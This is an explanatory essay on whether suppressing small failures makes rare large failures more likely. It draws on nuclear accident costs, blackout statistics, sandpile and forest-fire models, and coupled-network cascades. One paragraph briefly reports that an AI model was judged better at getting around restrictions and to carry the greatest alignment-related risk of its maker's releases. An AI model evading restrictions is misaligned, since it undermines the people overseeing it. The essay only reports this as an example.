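# Whether suppressing frequent small failures makes rare large failures more likely

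## The claim and three things it can mean

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the industry built control-room simulators for individual plants, searched its designs for weak points and wrote new emergency instructions. Reactors had accidents less often, and the typical accident now costs a little over a quarter of what it did before. Yet the three costliest accidents on record all came afterwards, at Chernobyl in 1986, Tsuruga in 1995 and Fukushima in 2011.

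The claim is that suppression, meaning any measure that prevents or stops small failures, can make rare, very large failures more likely. People who study forests, power grids, banks and software have described similar patterns, and many suspect a common cause. The textbook example is a forest where firefighters put out every small fire, which leaves more wood to burn in the next one. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), the source of the nuclear figures, treats it as well known that better safety and control suppress small events, often at the expense of "more and/or larger occasional extreme events".

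That "and/or" hides a good deal. Someone who makes the claim might mean any of these:

- Large failures happen more often, counted per year (the frequency reading).
- Large failures make up a larger share of all failures (the share reading).
- The failures that remain are more severe on average (the severity reading).

Only the frequency reading implies that suppression has caused a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. (This includes making a large failure larger, since the failure then crosses some higher threshold.) The share and severity readings can become true just because there are fewer small failures.

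### What subtraction does

Suppose a system has 100 failures a year, 95 small and 5 large. A small failure does 1 unit of damage and a large one does 100. Engineers then prevent 90 of the small ones. The table shows the result under three assumptions about the large failures.

| | Small | Large | Large share | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 95 | 5 | 5% | 6 | 595 |
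| After, large failures unchanged | 5 | 5 | 50% | 51 | 505 |
| After, large failures fall to 3 | 5 | 3 | 38% | 38 | 305 |
| After, large failures rise to 7 | 5 | 7 | 58% | 59 | 705 |

If the large failures stay at five, their share of all failures still rises from 5% to 50%, and the average cost of a failure rises more than eightfold. This is a selection effect, meaning that the remaining failures are more severe on average only because the mild ones were removed. Even if the large failures fall from five to three, their share and the average cost are far higher than before. So an engineer who reports that "the incidents we still get are much worse" has given no evidence about whether suppression backfired.

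The frequency reading still deserves attention, as the total cost column shows. Preventing 90 small failures saves 90 units, but one extra large failure a year costs 100.

Whether the nuclear accident record has improved since 1980 depends on the measure. Of the fifteen costliest accidents that Wheatley and colleagues list, eleven happened before 1980 and four after, which looks like progress, especially since the number of working reactors grew until about 1990. Those fifteen each cost more than roughly 1.3 billion dollars. Of the accidents that cost more than 10 billion, none happened before 1980 and three happened after. Among accidents above 20 million dollars, the median cost fell from 283 million to 77 million, but the average rose. The listed costs imply that it was at most about 1.8 billion before 1980 and at least 3.6 billion since. Without Fukushima, though, the listed costs are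 not enough to tell whether the average rose. Wheatley and colleagues also think it plausible that the industry began to report more of its small accidents after 1979, which would lower the median without making any plant safer.

### Tails, power laws and cascades

A failure-size distribution gives the frequency of failures at each size, measured by area burned, power lost or money lost. Its tail covers the rare, very large failures, and its most important property is how fast frequency falls as size increases. Under an exponential law, every fixed increase in size (say, another 500 megawatts) divides the frequency by the same factor. Under a power law, it takes a fixed multiple of size (say, a doubling) to do this, so large failures are far more common than under an exponential law.

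Blackouts show how big the difference is. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) analysed 22 years of reports from the grid that serves western North America in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*. By their figures, 1,000 blackouts would take about 200 years, and on average 441 of them would exceed 500 megawatts, 243 would exceed 1,000, 45 would exceed 5,000 and 18 would exceed 10,000. The count falls by a factor of about ten between 500 and 5,000 megawatts, and by nearly fourteen between 1,000 and 10,000. The power law holds only for the larger blackouts, because between 100 and 1,000 megawatts the count falls by a factor of little more than three. If every further 500 megawatts had reduced the count by the same ratio as the step from 500 to 1,000, a blackout above 10,000 megawatts would happen about once in 37,000 years instead of about once in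 11.

Researchers quote exponents under two conventions that are easy to confuse. Some count all the failures above a given size, and others give the density of failures at that size, which falls more steeply, with an exponent exactly 1 lower. The western blackouts have an exponent of about −1 by the first convention and about −2 by the second. All the exponents below are for densities.

Large blackouts usually grow through a cascade, a chain of failures in which each failed part puts load or stress on others. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) describes the steps. For example, a transmission line short-circuits through an untrimmed tree, and protective equipment disconnects it. Its power shifts to other lines, some far away. If that pushes one of them past its limit, it disconnects too, and the lines still working have less margin, the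 distance between how hard they run and the point at which they fail. In August 2003 a cascade cut off 50 million people in eight American states and two Canadian provinces.

Suppose ten lines each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. If instead the first line has a 1% chance of failing and each failure gives the next line a 50% chance, the chance that all ten fail is about one in 51,000. This dependence alone does not produce a power law, which requires cascades to be balanced between dying out and growing uncontrollably. Self-organized criticality (SOC) is one explanation of why a real grid might be near that balance. It is the theory that slow loading and sudden release bring a system there without anyone tuning it.

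### Why the tail can dominate the cost

Risk, in this literature, is frequency multiplied by cost. Dobson, Newman and colleagues (2002), in *An Initial Complex Systems Analysis of the Risks of Blackouts*, worked an example in which the frequency of blackouts of size S falls as S<sup>−1.2</sup> and their cost rises in proportion to S:

risk ∝ S<sup>−1.2</sup> × S = S<sup>−0.2</sup>

A blackout ten times larger is about 16 times rarer and ten times as costly, so the risk (frequency times cost) falls by a factor of only 1.6. That is the risk per megawatt, which understates the share from large blackouts because each tenfold range of sizes is ten times as wide as the one below it. Blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts therefore cost 6.3 times (10<sup>0.8</sup>) as much in total as those of 100 to 1,000 megawatts, and the next range up costs 6.3 times as much again. Under an exponential law,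 the risk would peak at an intermediate size and then fall rapidly, so a planner could largely ignore the largest failures.

The estimate of −1.2 is not very solid. Dobson and colleagues got −1.23, give or take 0.64, when they fitted fifteen years of North American data, and the exponents they collected from five countries in 2007 ran from −1.3 to −2.0. The value matters because, if cost is proportional to size, an exponent of −2 means that the failures in each tenfold range of sizes cost the same in total. If the fall is steeper than that, the small failures cost more in total than the large ones.

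Real blackouts are close enough to the boundary that the result depends heavily on the assumption about cost. With cost proportional to the power lost, Carreras and colleagues found that western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carried between two and three times the risk of those from 100 to 1,000. With cost proportional to the power lost raised to the exponent 1.5, which they prefer because larger blackouts also last longer, the ratio was nearly twelve. Both ratios leave out indirect costs such as social disorder, which would raise them. It seems fairly safe to conclude that large blackouts carry most of the risk, but how much more they carry than smaller ones is unknown.

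A heavy tail also makes the severity reading very hard to test, because the average depends on whether a very large event falls within the period. Carreras and colleagues put the true average western blackout at about 1,500 megawatts. When they resampled the record, the average over a single year came within 500 megawatts of that value only 15% of the time, and the average over ten years only slightly more than half the time. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) addresses the same problem in customers' costs and proposes averaging the logarithm of the cost instead. The nuclear figures are just as sensitive to very large events. In the 2015 version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Fukushima alone made up nearly 60% of all damage since 1946. In the abstract of the 2017 journal version, Fukushima and Chernobyl together cost nearly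 five times as much as the other 173 events combined, roughly double the ratio that the earlier figures imply.

### How small and large failures might be connected

A power law in failure sizes does not prove that small and large failures belong to one process, or that changing the small ones must affect the large. Dobson and colleagues, who believe the two are connected, pointed out in 2002 that a grid where large and small blackouts are independent could produce exactly the same distribution as one where they are coupled.

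*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) offers a rival explanation of this kind. In its model, the exponent comes entirely from city sizes, which also follow a power law. Nearly 98% of the simulated blackouts involve a single disconnection at moderate loading, and 90% do at high loading. Large blackouts in the model happen mainly because a large city loses power, rather than through a long chain of small failures.

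So the argument needs a mechanism, and there are several candidates:

- Stored load: fuel, debt or whatever else small failures would have released builds up and feeds a large one.
- Human response: people who see fewer failures run the system harder, borrow more or watch it less closely.
- Design trade-off: protection against expected failures leaves the system weaker against unexpected ones, as the theory of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) holds.
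- Shared cause: one defect produces both small and large failures, so fixing it reduces both.
- No link: large failures have causes of their own, and suppression changes only the share and the average.

Stored load, human response and design trade-offs can each make the frequency reading true. If small and large failures share a cause, the reading is false and suppression is a good idea. More than one of these mechanisms can operate in the same system. Carreras and colleagues note that some measures against small blackouts also reduce large ones, while others make large ones more likely, sometimes after a delay.

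Human response is probably the hardest of these to isolate, because people tend to rely more on a system when it has also improved in other ways. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned release yet (roughly, the one that best kept to intended behaviour) and that people used it more autonomously than any earlier model. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company also thought the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. That fits the pattern, but the model was also much more capable than its predecessors, including at getting around restrictions, which would raise the risk even if users had not changed their habits.

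### What would establish the frequency reading

The frequency reading is a causal claim, so testing it means comparing what happened with what would have happened without suppression, and a trend alone doesn't provide that comparison. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) quotes a finding by Hines and colleagues that large blackouts in the United States did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to mitigate them. The trend would look the same if the efforts achieved nothing, if they worked but growing demand cancelled the gain, or if they prevented some large blackouts and caused others.

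Better evidence would come from comparing similar regions with different policies, or places that adopted the same policy at different dates. Researchers should also set the threshold for "large" before making the comparison and not change it afterward, because the nuclear count reverses when the threshold rises from 1.3 to 10 billion dollars.

Simulation offers a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can run the same system with and without suppression. Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, studied mitigation using a simulated grid that is upgraded over time. But a simulation contains only the links its builders put there. It can show that a mechanism is able to make large blackouts more likely, but not whether the mechanism is strong enough to matter in a real grid.

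The comparison also has to run for a long time. In Dobson and colleagues' 2007 models, an upgrade that at first made blackouts less frequent could eventually lead to more large ones, so an evaluation that stopped early would count it as a success. Large failures are also so rare that chance strongly affects the count. If a western blackout above 10,000 megawatts happens once every 11 years on average, a 22-year record will include two on average. Suppression that doubled the rate would raise that average to four, but four or more would occur about one time in seven even if the rate had not changed.

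## Stored load in sandpile models: fewer cascades, larger cascades

Sandpile models show the stored-load mechanism in its simplest form. Sand arrives one grain at a time and leaves only during cascades. When a cascade is prevented, the sand it would have shed stays in the pile, and later cascades have to shed it.

### How the pile reaches criticality

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced the sandpile in 1987, on a square grid where grains fall off the edges. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, put it on a random network in which every node has three neighbours and can hold two grains. It works like this:

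1. A grain lands on a random node.
2. If the node now holds three grains, it is over capacity and topples, sending one grain to each neighbour.
3. Each grain that moves has a small chance, ε, of vanishing on the way.
4. Any neighbour that now holds three grains topples too, and so on until no node holds more than two.
5. Only then does the next grain land.

Suppose node A holds two grains and its neighbours B, C and D hold two, one and none. A grain lands on A, which topples and sends one grain to each neighbour. If no grains vanish, B now has three and topples too, sending one back to A. C now has two and is full, meaning it will topple when the next grain reaches it. The size of a cascade is the number of topplings. If the first grain had landed on D, nothing would have toppled and the size would have been zero.

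In the sandpile, a power law requires each toppling to cause about one further toppling on average, a condition called criticality. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) raises the objection that a real system has no reason to sit at this special value unless somebody tunes it. Bak answered that the system's own behaviour changes the value.

When a sandpile is sparse, most grains land on nodes with room and stay there, so the load grows and each toppling becomes more likely to cause another. When the pile is very full, long cascades shed more sand than arrives, so the load falls. The pile settles at the load where each dropped grain leads, on average, to the loss of one grain. If grains rarely vanish, losing one takes a great many topplings, so the pile settles close to criticality.

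On an infinite network, the pile becomes exactly critical as ε shrinks towards zero, and the density of cascade sizes falls as size to the power −3/2. The number of cascades above a given size is then inversely proportional to the square root of that size, so a tenfold increase in that size reduces the number by a factor of only about three.

### The average that suppression cannot change

The balance between sand in and sand out also fixes the average cascade. Each drop adds one grain. A cascade of s topplings moves 3s grains, and a fraction ε of them vanish, so it removes 3εs grains on average. Over a long period the two must be equal:

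3ε⟨s⟩ = 1

Here ⟨s⟩ is the average number of topplings per dropped grain, including drops that cause no cascade. If 5% of moving grains vanish (ε = 0.05), ⟨s⟩ is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. If 0.1% vanish, it is 333.

Noël and colleagues then add a controller, who cannot change ε, the network or the toppling rule. The controller can only influence where each new grain lands, either on a full node, where it starts a cascade, or on a node with room. They call the fraction of drops that start a cascade μ. If nobody intervenes, μ is just the fraction of nodes that are full. Since the average over all drops cannot change, the average size of the cascades that do occur must be

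1/(3εμ)

With ε = 0.05, this gives 6.7 topplings per cascade when 99% of drops start a cascade and 133 when only 5% do. Cascades are about twenty times rarer and twenty times larger in the second case, but the total number of topplings is the same.

Noël and colleagues compare a low μ to extinguishing all forest fires, or to engineering a power grid to have no blackouts, even small ones. They compare a high μ to setting off snow avalanches on purpose. The fire comparison is a little loose, because a firefighter stops a fire after it has started, while the controller steers the grain away before a cascade starts. But the derivation depends only on the load staying where it is, which happens in both cases.

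The result also holds on other networks. In *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model*, de Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026) prove that on any finite network where grains leave only at an exit, the average avalanche size in an uncontrolled pile depends only on the network's shape. It equals the average time a random walker takes to reach an exit, moving along each link at a fixed rate. For example, in a row of 99 sites with an exit at each end, their formula gives an average of about 842 topplings per grain.

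### Why the tail becomes heavier

Suppression pushes the sandpile towards criticality. This is worse than every cascade becoming moderately larger, which would also raise the average cascade size.

When the controller keeps new grains off full nodes, the grains land on nodes that still have room and use up that room. Full nodes then end up next to each other more often. This lets cascades spread further, because on a network with few short loops, a cascade spreads almost entirely through nodes that were already full when it began. A node that topples partway through a cascade got its grain from one neighbour, so it has two others that may not have toppled yet. With ε = 0.05, each of the two grains it sends them has a 95% chance of arriving, and a grain that arrives causes a toppling if the neighbour is full. If 52% of these neighbours are full, each toppling causes an average of 2 × 0.95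 × 0.52, or about 0.99, further topplings. The average reaches 1, the critical value, when 52.6% are full.

Applying the equations of Noël and colleagues to three values of μ, again with ε = 0.05, gives the following:

| Drops that start a cascade | Neighbours of full nodes that are also full | Further topplings per toppling | Mean cascade size | Cascades of 100 or more | Cascades of 1,000 or more |
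|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 42% | 0.79 | 6.7 | 1 in 3,000 drops | practically never |
| 50% | 47% | 0.89 | 13 | 1 in 130 drops | 1 in 100 million drops |
| 5% | 52% | 0.99 | 133 | 1 in 140 drops | 1 in 730 drops |

These predictions are approximate because the equations allow each node to topple at most once. But simulations on a network of a million nodes gave size distributions close to those predicted for both 99% and 5%. An uncontrolled pile lies between those two.

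The last column clearly fits the frequency reading, because very large cascades become more common per drop. But the result depends on the threshold. Going from 50% to 5% makes cascades of 100 or more topplings very slightly rarer, because the pile has a tenth as many cascades and each is about nine times as likely to reach that size. Someone who defined "large" as 100 or more topplings would conclude that suppression barely changed the frequency of large cascades and did not increase it.

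Past records would mislead a planner who measured cascade sizes at 50% and expected them to stay the same after nine in ten cascades had been prevented. The planner would forecast one cascade of 100 or more in every 1,300 drops, when the true figure is one in 140. For cascades of 1,000 or more, the forecast would be one in a billion. Noël and colleagues make the general point that a model fitted to measurements of the existing system can describe it well and still fail to predict what control will do, because control changes the measured quantities.

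Triggering cascades on purpose has the opposite effect. If nearly every drop lands on a full node, sand leaves in many small cascades before full nodes can form large connected groups. Other researchers have found the same effect with other triggers. In *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models* (2013), setting off avalanches at nearly critical sites made very large ones less likely within a chosen area. *Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks* (2013) extended this to whole networks by triggering avalanches at some of the most-connected nodes. *Controlling Cost in Sandpile Models Through Local Adjustment of Drive* (2019) instead adjusts how sand is added in two versions of the sandpile.

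Both strategies get harder the further someone takes them. Frequent cascades leave few full nodes for the controller to find, while rare cascades leave so many that they are hard to avoid. Noël and colleagues suggest one way to represent this, in which pushing μ to 0 or 1 would take infinite effort. So a suppressor has to work hardest when the stored load is greatest, and any lapse then is likely to cause a large cascade.

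### When the trade is worth making

Suppression may still be the better policy if the cost of a cascade is proportional to its size. In that case, suppression leaves the average cost per drop unchanged, because the average size is unchanged. Noël and colleagues also assign a benefit of 1 to every drop that causes no cascade, on the grounds that infrastructure and investments usually make money on uneventful days. Suppression adds more of these days without raising the total cost, so the best μ is as close to zero as possible.

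The answer changes when cost rises faster than size. Take a cost proportional to size raised to the exponent 1.5, which Carreras and colleagues prefer for blackouts. Over twenty drops, twenty cascades of 6.7 topplings and one of 133 involve the same number of topplings. But the twenty small ones cost about 340 in total and the large one costs about 1,540. (Real cascades vary around the mean, which makes the large ones more expensive still.)

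The controller then has to weigh quiet days against very large cascades, and the best μ can be somewhere in the middle. Noël and colleagues worked out two examples with ε = 0.05, assuming that sizes follow a power law with an exponential cutoff:

- If a cascade of size s costs 0.01 × s<sup>1.3</sup>, the best policy lets about 24% of drops start a cascade.
- If each toppling costs 0.03 up to a size of 1,000 and 0.5 beyond that, it is about 37.5%.

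These cost figures don't describe any real system, but they show that the best policy can be to suppress some cascades, though far from all of them. The direction in which the optimum moves is probably more useful than the percentages. The optimal μ rises when large cascades become more expensive relative to small ones, and it rises faster when ε is small. Triggering can only achieve so much, because μ cannot go above 1. If sand leaks slowly and large cascades are very expensive, the pile is costly to run even if every drop starts a cascade.

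### A forest with a fire brigade

Newman, Carreras and colleagues used a lattice forest with a fire brigade to illustrate how putting out small fires can lead to larger ones. A lattice forest is a grid in which each cell is empty or holds a tree. At each step, a tree grows on each empty cell with probability p, and lightning strikes each cell with a much smaller probability f. If lightning hits a tree, fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. Trees correspond to the sand in a sandpile model, and only fire removes them.

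The same kind of accounting works here, with one difference. Trees grow only on empty cells, so a denser forest adds fewer of them. If a fraction d of the cells hold trees, growth per cell is p(1 − d) and lightning hits a tree with probability fd. Growth and burning have to balance, so the average number of trees burned per strike on a tree is

(p/f) × (1 − d)/d

Suppose p is 100 times f and trees cover 40% of the grid. The average fire burns 150 trees. A fire brigade now puts out nine fires in ten as soon as they start, and the forest thickens until trees cover, say, 50% of the grid. Lightning must now burn an average of 100 trees per strike on a tree, but only one fire in ten escapes the brigade, so each escaped fire burns 1,000 trees on average.

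In this example, the brigade reduces the total number of trees burned per year by a sixth, and the reduction lasts because the denser forest has less room for new growth. In the sandpile, there would be no reduction, because grains arrive at the same rate however full the pile is. So even a modest link between stored load and inflow weakens the conclusion, although the fires that escape are still nearly seven times as large.

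### Giving the load another way out

The sandpile result depends on load arriving steadily and leaving only through failures. If load can leave some other way, suppression does not necessarily lead to larger cascades.

de Jongh and colleagues study the most direct alternative. Before each drop, a controller may remove one grain from a chosen site, at a price measured in topplings. On a network where every node is linked to every other and to the exit, an uncontrolled pile averages one toppling per drop. Removing a grain before every drop eventually stops all topplings, large and small, and this is the best policy as long as a removal costs no more than one toppling.

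Removal can be worth far more than that on other networks. In a row of 99 sites, removing a grain from the middle site is worthwhile at any penalty up to 1,250 topplings, because a grain there has the furthest to go to reach an exit. As the penalty falls, the controller should also remove grains from sites on either side of the middle, and at a penalty of one toppling or less it should remove them anywhere. These results assume that the harm from an avalanche is proportional to its size. If large avalanches did disproportionately more harm, removal would presumably be worthwhile at even higher penalties, but de Jongh and colleagues leave that case to future work.

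The best place to remove sand is less obvious when the aim is to shrink only the next avalanche. In *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model*, de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026) analyse square blocks of full sites and find that the best location is a compromise between reducing the largest avalanches the most and reducing more of the avalanches that could start in the block.

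Another option is to raise ε, so that more of the moving sand vanishes. Doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 halves the average size per drop, whatever μ is. In the equations of Noël and colleagues, the sizes of the cascades that occur depend only on ε multiplied by μ. Doubling ε therefore thins the tail as much as doubling the number of cascades would, without adding any cascades. With ε doubled, a controller could prevent half of all cascades without making the remaining ones larger, so it matters a great deal that the controller in their model cannot change ε.

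Another possibility is to let the topplings happen but keep them in one place. The balance fixes only the average number of topplings, so the number of different nodes that topple can still change. That number may matter more if the damage is measured by, say, how many neighbourhoods lose power. Noël and colleagues argue that on a network with few short loops, the number of nodes that topple cannot fall below about half the number of topplings. It could fall much further on networks made up of tightly linked communities. They don't offer a strategy for confining topplings in this way, and a controller would presumably have to know how much sand each part of the network holds.

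The sandpile model also leaves out large failures that have a different cause from small ones. *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* (2023) examines extreme events that are larger and more common than the power law for smaller events predicts. These extreme events usually come from a self-amplifying process that plays no part in the small ones. An estimate of the tail based only on the balance of sand would miss them, and triggering small cascades might do little to prevent them.

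## Cascades in coupled networks and the effect of reinforcing nodes

*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) describes the United States electrical grid as more than 3,200 separately owned grids, with links that carry more and more load. A link lets an overloaded grid pass load to its neighbour, but it also lets failures spread from the neighbour. An operator might want to cut the links to stop repeated small failures from spreading in from neighbouring grids.

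Brummitt and colleagues studied this choice by simulating two sandpiles, each on a random network of 2,000 nodes with three neighbours per node. In both, 1% of the moving grains vanish. Each node has a probability p of getting one extra link to a node in the other network. A node with an extra link can hold three grains instead of two.

### The best number of links depends on the cascade size

| Topplings in one network | Value of p at which such cascades are rarest |
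|---|---|
| 1 to 51 | 0 |
| 100 to 150 | Either extreme (they are commonest near 0.05) |
| 400 or more | About 0.075 |

These counts include every cascade that reaches the network, wherever it began. Cascades of more than 1,000 topplings were about 70% rarer at p = 0.075 than at p = 0.001. So an operator who removed almost every link, lowering p from 0.075 to 0.001, would have fewer small cascades but more than three times as many of these large ones. This fits the frequency reading, and removing the links is not obviously reckless.

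Small and large cascades can't both become rarer, because the sand leaving the networks must balance the sand added. At p = 0.075, a toppling moves 3.075 grains on average instead of 3, so the average number of topplings per dropped grain is only about 2% lower than in separate networks. If cascades above 1,000 topplings become much rarer, smaller cascades must therefore make up nearly all of the lost topplings.

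Links make large cascades rarer because they divert load in the middle of a cascade. In an isolated network, each toppling causes about one further toppling, ignoring the grains that vanish. In the approximation Brummitt and colleagues use, links reduce this to 1 − p/4 in the same network and add p/4 in the neighbour. At p = 0.075, these values are 0.981 and 0.019. The small reduction applies at every step, so if nothing came back from the neighbour, the average cascade would stop after about 53 topplings. Most of the load that crosses over stays there, because most cascades in the neighbour are small.

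As p increases further, more of the diverted load returns, and more of the neighbour's large cascades spread into the network. When p exceeds about 0.075, these effects outweigh the benefit of diverting load.

The exact optimum depends on the networks' size and how many neighbours each node has. It moves to about 0.12 in networks half the size, and to about 0.2 if each node in those smaller networks also has four neighbours instead of three. Two coupled networks can also have different optima. When nodes had three neighbours in one network and four in the other, the first network did best at about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3. Cascades that spread from the higher-capacity network to the lower-capacity one are also larger than those that spread the other way, which Brummitt and colleagues think could start an arms race for capacity.

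They also ran the sandpile on maps of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 buses (the points where lines, generators and transformers meet). Eight links join these grids. The largest cascades within a grid became smaller as the number of links rose from zero to eight to sixteen. They had no principled way to add many more links, so the real maps support only the finding that isolation makes the largest cascades worse. The evidence that too many links also make them worse comes from the random networks.

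That second half has held up less well. Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019), in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks*, repeated the experiment on networks in which a few hubs have very many links. Large cascades again became rarer with the first links between networks, but in three of the four wiring patterns their frequency then stayed roughly flat. It rose again only when nodes within each network mostly had neighbours with a similar number of links and the links between networks were random.

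### Larger cascades across both networks

Links between the networks can protect one of them, but when Brummitt and colleagues counted topplings in both networks together, the largest cascades grew as p increased. This might be because the links give failures more routes between the networks, or because each added link also adds capacity, which lets the pair store more sand.

They separated the two explanations with a rewiring test on networks of 1,000 nodes. They converted some of the links inside each network into links between the networks, which created new routes without adding capacity. Raising p from 0.005 to 0.1 this way enlarged the biggest cascades by an average of only 1.4 topplings, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Adding new links instead enlarged them by about 205 topplings, close to the 190 grains of extra capacity, so nearly all of the growth came from the additional stored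 load. Grid owners usually build new lines rather than reroute old ones, so they would tend to get the larger system-wide cascades along with the local protection.

A network's risk of very large cascades also depends on its neighbour's policy. Turalska and Swami (2020), in *Greedy control of cascading failures in interdependent networks*, gave each of two linked sandpiles its own controller, of the kind Noël and colleagues used. A network that avoided cascades had fewer very large ones when linked to a neighbour that allowed many small cascades, because it could shed its excess load there. This left the neighbour worse off, and Turalska and Swami call the relationship parasitic. An operator may therefore have few failures of any size because a neighbour has many.

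Their calculation of the best settings is less convincing. They say large cascades should cost disproportionately more than small ones, but their formula raises size to the power 0.75, so a large cascade costs less per toppling than a small one. They also chose the formula so that an uncontrolled pile would come out best.

### Networks that degrade and get repaired

Suppression is dangerous in a sandpile because load accumulates. Lin, Burghardt and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings*, found a related danger in a model that has no load at all. Every node has three neighbours and is either weak or strong, and each step works like this:

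1. The simulation picks a random node. If it is strong, it becomes weak and the step ends. If it is weak, it fails.
2. Any weak node fails as soon as one of its neighbours has failed. A strong node fails once two of its neighbours have failed.
3. When the cascade stops, all failed nodes go back into service.
4. Each weak node that failed has a small chance of becoming strong.

Lin and colleagues compare this with a version in which strong nodes never fail. In that version, a cascade can't spread beyond the cluster of connected weak nodes where it began. Failure sizes in a network of a million nodes then follow a power law up to a cutoff.

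When strong nodes can fail, most failures still follow a power law, but in a separate group of events, each takes down over 99.9% of the network. Lin and colleagues call these dragon kings, the usual name for extreme events that don't fit the power law.

A strong node next to a failed cluster survives unless two of its links lead to failed nodes. Small clusters have few links to the outside, so two of those links rarely lead to the same strong node. The number of pairs of links grows roughly with the square of the cluster's size, so this chance rises quickly as clusters get larger, much as the chance of a shared birthday rises with the number of people in a room. Once a strong node fails, it can bring down another weak cluster, which puts more strong nodes at risk.

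A system-wide failure can start from a cluster that is a small part of the network. The initial cluster size that gives a 50% chance of system-wide failure grows as the number of nodes to the power 0.59, so a network ten times larger needs an initial cluster only about four times larger. When failed nodes had a 0.1% chance of reinforcement, 0.014% of initial clusters, or about one in 7,000, reached this size. An operator could therefore see thousands of contained failures in a row and still have little evidence that the next one will be contained.

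### Random and targeted reinforcement

In this model, reinforcing failed nodes slightly more often breaks up large weak clusters. This greatly reduces system-wide failures, which need an unusually large cluster to start them, and it reduces other large failures too. By the formula that Lin and colleagues fitted, very large clusters start to become exponentially rarer at around 2,600 nodes if the chance of reinforcement is 0.1%, and at around 1,300 if it is 0.2%.

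They then kept the budget the same but changed which nodes they reinforced. Their method picks a few weak nodes at random, finds the cluster each belongs to, and reinforces a random node in the largest of these clusters. System-wide failures become rarer by orders of magnitude when the method samples several nodes, up to seven in their tests. If it samples only one, reinforcement is effectively random, and these failures become more frequent than under the original repair rule.

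The share of weak nodes stays about the same under every strategy, so about the same number of failures start per step. More of them take down the whole network, so this increase isn't a selection effect.

Random reinforcement does worse than no strategy at all because it loses the implicit targeting in the original rule. Under that rule, a weak node in a cluster of 1,000 fails whenever the simulation picks any of the 1,000, so it fails, and has a chance of being reinforced, about 1,000 times as often as a weak node with only strong neighbours. Repairing what fails therefore directs effort to the largest clusters without anyone having to map the network.

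Once a failure has begun, the size of the first weak cluster also predicts with high accuracy whether the failure will become system-wide. The overall share of weak nodes is usually a poor guide to when a system-wide failure will occur. An inspector could find the dangerous parts of such a network by searching locally, but probably couldn't predict when it would fail.

### Which small failures, and where

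Small failures have different effects in these models. In a single sandpile, they remove load. In linked sandpiles, many of the small cascades that an operator avoids by isolating its network come from the neighbouring one, but the links that let them in also let the operator's own load out. In the model of Lin and colleagues, small failures do not remove load, but they trigger repairs where weak nodes are connected. Preventing small failures by reinforcing nodes is safe in that model if the reinforcement goes to the large clusters, but harmful if it replaces targeted repairs with scattered ones.

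So the number of small failures prevented is a poor measure of whether suppression will backfire. It would be more useful to know whether those failures were carrying load away and, if so, where that load now goes. If they weren't, the next question is whether the remaining weak parts are next to each other.

Load can also produce dragon kings without any weak or strong nodes. *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems* derives when this happens in an ordinary sandpile. If sand arrives in large steps and little of it vanishes, the pile can go well past the critical load before a major cascade begins, and that cascade runs until the surplus is gone. The step size at which these events appear is roughly proportional to the vanishing fraction to the power 2/3. If that fraction falls to an eighth of its value, the steps must be a quarter of the size to avoid them. The remedy is to let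 more load leave or to add it in smaller steps.

The same work also reports a separate peak of very large events in the version where strong nodes cannot fail, once the share of weak nodes passes a critical value, which complicates the comparison that Lin and colleagues drew. The peak grows gradually from small sizes in that version, whereas it appears suddenly at a large size in the version where strong nodes can fail. So nodes that never fail make a network safer, but they don't guarantee that every failure stays small.

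*Sandpile cascades on oscillator networks* (2021) combines a sandpile model with a network of oscillators that tend to synchronise. Load builds up to a tipping point, and then each cascade sets off a larger one until the whole network is involved. The network then regains synchrony much faster than it regains the lost load, and the cycle repeats.

### How well the rules describe real flows

A toppling node passes its sand only to its neighbours, whereas a failed power line can overload distant lines while the ones in between keep working. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades*, list this difference as a basic limitation of all avalanche models. A model that reroutes flows can include these distant overloads, and may therefore give a different estimate of how much protection a distant neighbour provides.

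Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that their sandpile model doesn't obey the physical laws of electric circuits or carry load from sources to consumers. A toppled node can also immediately receive more sand, while a disconnected power line usually stays out for the rest of the cascade.

Their mathematics assumes that a node at rest is equally likely to hold any amount of sand it has room for, but Turalska and colleagues found that nodes are usually fuller than this assumption implies. The nodes that receive sand late in a large cascade fit the assumption better, which may be why the predicted power law still appears. The 0.075 optimum comes from simulation, so it doesn't depend on the assumption.

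Moderate coupling also helps in some models with other rules. *Dynamic Coupling Strategy for Interdependent Network Systems Against Cascading Failures* (2022) considers networks that can pass the same kind of load to each other, such as passengers switching between transport systems, and reports that they are generally most robust at an intermediate level of coupling. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, describes a similar model in which some levels of coupling make it more likely that both networks survive. These results make it less likely that the benefit is specific to sandpile models.

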